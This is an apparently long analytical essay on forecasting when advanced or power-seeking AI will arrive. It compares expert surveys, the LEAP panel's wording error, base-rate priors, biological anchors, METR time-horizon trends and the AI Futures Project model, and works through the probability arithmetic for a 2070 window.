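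Each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 40 years. To get the probability by any given year, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times, to each person's points. The probability starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%, and two parameters control how soon and how steeply it rises.

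A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually cannot match three points exactly. For the person just described, a curve that reaches 50% at 20 years and 90% at 40 years reaches 10% at about 8 years instead of 10. The same curve gives a 95% chance within 47 years, or by 2070 for someone answering in 2023. That 95% comes from the shape of the curve, because the person never gave a probability for 2070.

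The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent the belief that the event will never happen. The LEAP question on AGI handles this better, because respondents first give the chance that AGI comes before 2100, and then the year.

After fitting the curves, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and the mean reached 50% in 2047. This is not the typical respondent's date. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 80% and 10%, the mean is 60% but the median is 80%, because the one sceptic pulls down the mean. LEAP reports medians, so the two surveys would give different dates even if the same people had answered the same question.

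Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, which readers can't see in the final graph. The narrow band around the 2023 curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how much researchers agreed. It shrank from 2022 to 2023 because the sample grew.

### The LEAP question about votes

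In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The white paper originally reported the result for the rapid scenario as the average expert seeing "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match it, although the panelists had not given that probability.

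Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works out how it affects the numbers. The problem involves three different quantities.

- The probability that progress is rapid. This is what most readers want, and what the white paper appeared to give.
- The probability that the panel's most common choice is "rapid". A footnote described the question in roughly this way.
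- The share of the panel that will choose "rapid". This is what the institute actually asked for.

A panelist might think that rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it is not. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. If she reported 36%, a reader who took it as her probability of rapid progress would overstate her view by more than half.

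A forecast of the share is harder still. Suppose she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. If it scored them by the size of the error without squaring, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, even though her opinion about AI would be the same.

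We cannot work backwards from the published 23% to how likely panelists thought rapid progress was. One panelist may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and that everyone will recognise it. Another may give the same answer because they have no opinion on progress and expect the panel to choose at random. Some panelists also probably did not answer the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The 23% is probably a mixture of answers to all three questions.

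The institute accepted the point about wording and changed the white paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so forecasts can be scored against panelists' votes but not against progress itself. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about colleagues is useful because even a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can predict what the others will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the white paper's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal agreed that the rest of the work was still valid.

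It is reasonable to want to score forecasts, but a scoreable question is only useful if people can tell what the answer means. titotal suggests first asking panelists for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, to get their opinions, and then asking them to predict what the panel will say, which can be scored.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slowest, labeled "slow," included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, so panelists who expected less progress still had to choose it. Calling this future "slow" may have led other panelists to expect more progress.

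The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on a vote, since it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To convert this into the probability that AGI exists, let v be the probability of a yes vote, r the probability that the panel votes yes if AGI exists, and f the probability that it votes yes if AGI does not exist. The probability of AGI is then (v − f) ÷ (r − f). If we guess 95% for r and 10% for f, the experts' 80% before 2100 becomes 82%, but 20% by 2039 becomes 12%. The vote is a bigger problem for near dates because mistaken yes votes matter more when AGI is unlikely.

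### Who answers

A response rate of 15% can produce a large error. Suppose that the people who answered gave the premise a probability of 70% on average, and that those who did not answer would have given it 50%. The average for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 50%, or 53%. A larger sample of the same kind of people would have the same bias.

The evidence on whether the AI Impacts surveys suffer from such a bias is fairly reassuring. Grace and colleagues paid respondents, and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people with strong views about the future of AI. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. This is also a weakness, because over 90% were giving opinions on something they had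 not studied closely.

These checks compare the respondents with other AI researchers, so they cannot show whether AI researchers are biased as a group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and people do tend to choose careers in fields they expect to progress. Within the field, all three AI Impacts surveys found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

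On Metaculus and in forecasting groups, people choose the topic for themselves. Three groups answered questions with the same four-part definition of AGI, as 80,000 Hours reports:

- The 33 superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance by about 2048.
- Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when its members forecast in 2023.
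- Metaculus forecasters gave 25% by 2029 in February 2026.

The definition can't explain the eighteen-year gap between the superforecasters and Samotsvety. Some of it must come from timing, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released. The rest probably comes from who was in each group. People who think AI will be important spend more time studying it, which may improve their forecasts, but they also started with the belief that the forecast is supposed to test.

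### Whether knowing AI helps in forecasting it

Researchers know which problems have been solved, and they hear early about new methods. Leaders of AI companies can see systems that nobody outside has used. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the last eighteen months of progress and found the leaders only a little too optimistic, even though their financial and reputational stake in short timelines is a reason to discount what they say. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters had expected even slower progress than the experts.

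However, writing papers about one kind of algorithm is poor practice for judging the direction of a whole field. Grace and colleagues note that experts in many subjects have forecast badly, and that their own respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Averaging poor individual forecasts can still produce a good one, because independent errors cancel. But some errors in these surveys are clearly shared. If the wording of a question leads everyone to give later dates, or a new chatbot surprises everyone at once, averaging the answers of 2,778 people doesn't remove the error.

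Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on events, but mostly on political and economic events a few months or years away. 80,000 Hours thinks this skill won't necessarily carry over to an unprecedented technology decades away. It might, since much of the skill lies in habits such as starting from base rates and revising often, but base rates help less when nothing similar has happened before.

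The choice between the groups matters fairly little, because forecasts differ much more between individuals than between groups. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave such similar forecasts that only about 8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, not much more than chance would produce. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the fourth wave, found that experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and that where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In the eighth wave, however, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than experts did.

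A person who predicted recent AI progress correctly may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). That suggests both forecasts reflect a single belief about the speed of progress, which benchmark results could test. But a person can also expect HLMI late because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of when it will arrive, so two people could predict every score correctly and still disagree about the date. Epoch AI gives this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away.

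Expertise in AI, especially recent first-hand knowledge, therefore seems to improve forecasts somewhat, but not enough to justify relying on one group's median alone, and no one has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

### Turning an AGI figure into one for the timelines premise

For example, LEAP's experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Spreading the remaining 25% evenly up to 2100 gives about a 79% chance, if AGI comes, that it comes by the end of 2070. The adjusted chance of AGI by 31 December 2070 is therefore 0.80 × 0.79, or about 63%.

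To turn that AGI figure into one for APS systems, the estimator also needs the probability that people can build APS systems if AGI has arrived, and the probability that they can if it has not.

P(APS) = P(AGI) × P(APS | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(APS | no AGI)

The first probability is high, say 95%, but not certain, because a system might do office work very well without making plans that take power into account. The second is harder to estimate. An APS system only has to excel at some tasks that bring power, so it could well come first, and 40% seems reasonable. The result is 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.40, or about 75%.

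Most of the uncertainty comes from that 40%. If it were 20%, the answer would be 67%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave an 80% chance of APS systems and a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies a figure of about 67% if AGI always brings APS systems with it. Using that figure instead of the original 40% raises the answer to 85%. A range of 67% to 85% reflects this uncertainty better than 75% alone, and it is this wide because the AGI survey didn't ask for the figure.

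An estimator also has to allow for the delay between being able to build a system and the event the survey asks about. LEAP's AGI must be on sale and a majority of the panel must recognise it, and the Metaculus system must be publicly announced. If the delay is one year, the estimate for the end of 2028 is the survey's figure for the end of 2029. This raises the Metaculus probability from about 32% to 42%, assuming it grows evenly between the published dates. The same delay changes the LEAP figure for 2070 by less than one percentage point.

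Of the AI Impacts figures, the task version is the one to use, because APS systems need not be able to do every job, or even most jobs. Its date should be a range, from 2040 to 2057, to reflect the two forms of the question. The probability by any given year should then be lowered a little, because respondents assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The survey's age is a reason to raise it, since the answers date from October 2023, but where a newer survey covers the same ground, it is better to use that one than to guess how far researchers' views have moved.

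Three surveys that agree provide less evidence than three independent opinions would, because the respondents read the same news, use the same models and in some cases read each other's forecasts.

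## Estimating the date from trends and base rates

An estimator can avoid relying on other people's forecasts by looking at how long researchers have been trying to build advanced AI, how much computing power it probably requires, or how fast AI is improving at measured tasks. These estimates differ even more than the surveys do. A simple base rate gives about a 10% chance by 2070, while the recent trend in measured ability, if it continues, passes some very demanding thresholds by the early 2030s.

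### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used base rates to ask when someone should expect AGI if they knew how long AI research had been going on, but nothing about how well it was going. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson counts the years of research from 1956, the usual date for the beginning of the field.

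Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. Nobody knows how likely a trial is to succeed, so each failure slightly lowers the estimate. If each trial is a year and p is the probability of success in the first, the probability for the next year after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). With p = 1/300, it falls to 1/301 after one failure and 1/370 after 70. Someone who had seen one success and 299 failures in comparable trials before AI research began would make the same estimates.

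To get the chance of success over several years, we first work out the chance that every one of them fails. After 70 failures, that is 369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372, and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so after 43 more years only 369/412 is left. The general formula for success within k more years is

P = k / (1/p − 1 + n + k)

With p = 1/300, n = 70 (the years 1957 to 2026) and k = 43 (the years 2027 to 2069), this gives 43/(299 + 70 + 43) = 43/412, or 10.4%. Including 2070 raises it to 10.7%.

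The result depends heavily on p, which we have no good way to measure. *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), Davidson's summary of the work, points out that many fields have openly aimed at a very ambitious technology, so their record gives a rough idea of how often such projects succeed.

| Probability for the first year | Chance of AGI in the 43 years from 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3.9% |
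| 1/300 | 10.4% |
| 1/100 | 20.3% |
| 1/2 | 37.7% |

Even someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year gets only 38%, because seventy years without AGI outweigh almost any initial optimism, as long as every year counts the same.

But a year of research in the 1960s involved far fewer people than a year does now. Suppose one trial is the amount of research done in an average past year. If the next 43 years bring three times as much research as the last 70, they contain 210 trials, and the chance rises to 210/(299 + 70 + 210), or 36%. If research has always grown by 10% a year and continues to, the next 43 years will bring about 59 times as much research as the last 70, and the chance is 92%.

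That calculation assumes that each new researcher adds as much as the first ones did. Someone who expects diminishing returns could instead count each doubling of the total research effort as a trial. With the same 10% growth, the total has doubled about 13 times since the first year and will double about 6 more times by 2070. A probability of 1/10 for the first doubling then gives 6/(9 + 13 + 6), or 21%. The same history and growth rate can therefore produce 92% or 21%, depending on what counts as a trial.

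Davidson tried several of these choices, using researcher-years and computing power as well as calendar years. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also considered the possibility that AGI is impossible, which makes only a small difference. Someone who gave this a 10% chance in 1956 should now give it a 12% chance, because 70 failures are only slightly more likely if AGI is impossible than if it is merely difficult. This lowers the 10.4% to 9.2%.

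A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* seems too harsh in calling the whole approach useless on the grounds that there was no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability to give it. The formula at least requires a person who says 90% to explain what they know beyond the age of the field. A bigger problem is that the method counts 2026 as a failure of exactly the same kind as 1957. A machine that can do nearly everything a human can would raise the estimate no more than a program that plays draughts. By November 2026 Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, had himself made a "strong update towards shorter timelines", because AI was much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

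### Biological anchors

Models based on computing power ("compute") do take progress into account. The best known is from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

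The first of the model's two parts uses biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The low anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so the total is about 10^24 operations. The high anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed in the course of evolution, around 10^41 operations. Between them are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which depend on how long the network has to act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra put some weight on each anchor, which gave a wide distribution.

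The other part is how much compute somebody could afford in a given year:

affordable compute = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The last factor accounts for better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer operations. The estimated date is when the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount.

As a simplified example with made-up inputs, suppose that in 2020 the requirement is ten billion times the computation the biggest developer can afford, and that higher spending and cheaper chips together double the affordable amount every year. If algorithms also become 30% more efficient each year, the effective amount grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 a year and meets the requirement after 24 years, in 2044. If algorithms instead become 200% more efficient each year, which means their efficiency triples, the factor is 6 and the effective amount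 meets the requirement in 2033.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the input that matters most in judging Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the model's inputs with events in early 2026. It found that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the enormous data centres of recent years. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Her own report had warned about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

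So the model's biggest error made its dates too late. Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from around 2050 in 2020 to around 2040 in 2022 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons for the earlier dates included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and unexpectedly fast progress. She also considered possible regulation and the huge investment required, which pushed her dates later.

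The required compute is still the weakest part of the method. The anchors differ by 17 factors of ten, and no experiment short of building the system can show which is right. Faster growth brings the date closer and makes this uncertainty matter less, because the anchors then imply a narrower range of dates. In the example above, 17 factors of ten take 41 years to cross with slow algorithmic progress and 22 with fast progress.

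These compute-based estimates assume that enough compute, with good enough algorithms, would be sufficient to build power-seeking AI. If the missing ingredient is training data or a new idea that more compute doesn't help anyone find, available compute could reach the estimated requirement and such AI still couldn't be built.

### METR's time horizons

A forecaster can measure what AI can already do and extend the trend, instead of guessing what AI needs. Most people use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them in minutes.

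METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a three-hour horizon at 80%, since 1/(1 + 3/12) = 0.8.

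METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The newer results in that update show much faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on them, puts the recent rate at about a factor of ten a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share cannot keep growing for long.

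In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast the horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and her forecast already seemed much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Todd also underestimated the pace of progress in the figures he published in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026.

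The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long. As a result, there is no reliable estimate for the best models of late 2026. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

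Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a steady trend gives these dates:

| Horizon | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of full-time work (167 hours) | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | late 2029 | mid-2032 |

The middle row, for example, needs log2(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings, which take 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower one. Nobody knows which row corresponds to an APS system, but a forecaster who accepts the trend doesn't need to be very precise about the threshold, because multiplying the required horizon by ten delays the date by only 13 to 23 months.

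### Does the trend apply to real work?

Some of the objections to METR's chart concern the measurements. METR acknowledges that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* complained about this and about the wide confidence intervals. In the discussion of it, a commenter apparently from METR's staff agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem", but defended comparisons between models because much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for every model.

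*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the dates in the table by five to eight months, which is small compared with the difference between the columns.

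The scale itself is harder to defend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Part of the early growth thus required little improvement in ability, but above 30 minutes the relationship is close to what METR assumed, so there is less reason to doubt the recent growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so claims of "exponential" improvement mislead. A forecaster doesn't need equal steps if the trend and the threshold are on the same scale. But a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so the forecast date depends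 on which scale the forecaster assumes is straight. METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fits the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does, and that the data show no sign yet of the levelling-off that an S-shaped curve would require.

The most important objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff, a reading METR rejects. METR's horizons describe work that a newcomer could do without knowing the project, and its tasks come mainly from software. Its own studies found that AI does worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the overall quality of the result. METR found similar exponential trends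 in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several factors of ten.

Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap between benchmark results and real work may be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI with estimates of METR horizons for the same models. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If that factor stays constant, real work lags behind the benchmark by about 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by about three years if they double every seven months.

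Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. From February 2026, horizons on real work need to double about 12 times for AI to reach year-long projects. If they double only once a year, AI gets there around 2038 instead of 2028. That delay would greatly lower the estimated chance of APS systems by 2030 but barely change the estimate for 2070.

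One reason to expect a growing gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. On the other hand, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI can now often complete enormous software jobs if the result is easy to check, so METR's figures may be too low for that kind of work.

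Some of the skills that could qualify a system as APS are easy to check, such as hacking and much of engineering, while others are not, such as political strategy and choosing research directions. The trend is therefore better evidence about APS systems than about the automation of every job. It is weaker evidence about the other two parts of the definition, since a model could complete very long software tasks without using any understanding of power in its plans.

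### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a full forecasting model from trends like these. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone would arrive. The AI Futures Project later saw two weaknesses in this method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

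In August 2026 the project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The other, which the project prefers, uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the model predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

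The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study found an uplift of only between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If uplift today is only 1.04, the same calculation gives 2030. With Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 but the doubling time of 3.6 months that the employees' reports suggest, it gives November 2027.

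The full model simulates many futures with different inputs, and accounts for the growth of compute and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and coding uplift all gave similar dates, but this agreement deserves only modest weight because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it.

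The team also compares actual progress with its scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August forecasts were slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. All these figures assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so anyone who expects a war or a regulatory pause should use later dates and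 lower probabilities.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the newest forecast, was published on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

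Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by trying several extrapolations. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, and mid-2028 by extending the speed-up that AI company staff report. They also kept only the simulated futures from their August model in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, as they took METR's report to imply. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

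The February date warrants caution because it comes from the extreme edge of a model that had just failed a test, and its makers could not say with confidence what was wrong with it. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures showed so much acceleration by November. When the makers also required the futures to match their estimate for May 2026, the date moved later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the new evidence. Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and whether it does is the main assumption these forecasts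 have to make.

### Comparing the results for 2070

None of the three methods dates the arrival of APS systems directly, so a comparison can only be rough.

| Method | Event | By about 2036 | By the end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, counting years, p = 1/300 | AGI | 3% | 11% |
| Biological anchors, Cotra's 2022 figures | Transformative AI | 35% | about 80% |
| Trends in ability, Halstead's August 2026 forecast | Automated Coder | 80% (by January 2035) | over 80% |

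The 80% for 2070 is extrapolated from Cotra's 2022 estimates, which did not include that year. It assumes that the chance of no transformative AI keeps shrinking at the rate she gave for 2036 to 2050, which halves it from 40% in 2050 to 20% in 2070. Halstead's figure is for 2035 and can only rise for later dates, but it is for a less demanding standard than AGI, and he would need to lower it to account for the chance that people slow AI down.

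The base rate deliberately leaves out everything researchers have learned about AI, so it works better as a starting point, and averaging the three rows would be a mistake. A probability of 10.7% means odds of 0.12 to 1. Suppose that progress like that of the last few years is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2070 as in one where it does not. The odds become 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%. If such progress is 50 times as likely, the probability is 86%. Anyone who still says 10% has to argue that the recent progress is almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2070, which was a reasonable position in 2015 but is very hard to defend now. The base rate deserves more weight for technologies with no visible progress.

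Compute models are most useful for forecasts ten to thirty years ahead, because they show what a trend depends on. If task horizons grow quickly only while spending does, they will slow when spending growth slows, and extrapolating from a chart of task lengths would miss that. Cotra's original dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of listing the inputs and asking how long each can keep growing is still sound.

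Direct extrapolation deserves the most weight for about the next five years, since it starts from systems that already exist. It underestimated progress in early 2026, and a forecaster should allow for another error of that size in either direction. The choice between benchmark tasks and real work can move the estimated date from 2028 to 2038, so it may matter more than anything else in an estimate for a window that ends in 2030.

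## Turning uncertain dates into a probability for the window

Trends and surveys produce dates, such as "around 2038", but the risk argument requires a probability that can be multiplied by other probabilities. To get one, the estimator needs a probability distribution over all the possible dates, and then adds up the part that falls within the window.

### Reading the premise off a cumulative curve

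Take a made-up forecaster at the start of 2021 who spreads 100 percentage points over the possible arrival dates of APS systems.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 15% | 15% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 35% |
| 2041–2050 | 13% | 48% |
| 2051–2060 | 10% | 58% |
| 2061–2070 | 7% | 65% |
| After 2070 | 20% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

The running total is the cumulative probability, usually written F(t), and a graph of it against time is called a cumulative curve. This forecaster's credence in the timelines premise is F(2070), or 65%. If the window ended in 2050, the same forecast would give F(2050), or 48%.

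People usually quote the median, the date when the running total passes 50%, which here is about 2052. But another forecaster with the same median could be at 55% by 2070, or at 95%, so the median alone isn't enough to work out the probability of the premise. Two points are much better than one, and Adamczewski recommends always reporting at least two. The survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Adamczewski's reanalysis, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

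### One number, several curves

Forecasters often give a probability for only one date. Carlsmith, for example, gives 65% by 2070, so anyone who wants to know what that implies for 2030 has to assume a shape for the probability distribution over dates.

The simplest assumption is that every year is equally likely. There are 50 years from the start of 2021 to the end of 2070, so each year gets 65 ÷ 50 = 1.3 percentage points. The probability is then 13% by the end of 2030 and 39% by the end of 2050.

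Another is a constant hazard rate, meaning that each year, the systems have the same chance h of arriving if they have not arrived already. The chance that they do not arrive within 50 years is then (1 − h)^50. Setting this equal to 35% gives h = 1 − 0.35^(1/50), or about 2.1% a year. The probability that they arrive by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.979^10, or 19%, and by the end of 2050 it is 47%.

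Equal shares give lower probabilities before 2070 because they imply a rising hazard. The chance that the systems arrive in 2021 is 1.3%. If they still haven't arrived by the start of 2070, only 36.3 percentage points of probability remain, so the chance that they arrive that year is 1.3 out of 36.3, or 3.6%. A rising hazard might be right if progress is building towards these systems, but a forecaster who chose equal shares for simplicity probably didn't mean to claim it. Equal shares also can't continue to the end of the century, because they would add up to more than 100%.

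### Why many forecasters use a skewed curve

Most published date distributions rise quickly to an early peak and then fall away slowly. The lognormal distribution is a common way to draw this. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve, so being wrong by a factor of two is equally likely in either direction. Its formula is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / s)

where t is the wait in years, m is the median wait, s controls the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

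Suppose the forecaster picks a wide spread, s = 1.5. To give 65% at 50 years, the median has to be about 28 years. For the end of 2030, (ln 10 − ln 28)/1.5 is −0.69, and Φ(−0.69) is about 25%. The three shapes compare like this:

| By the end of | Equal each year | Constant hazard | Lognormal, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 2030 | 13% | 19% | 25% |
| 2050 | 39% | 47% | 52% |
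| 2070 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
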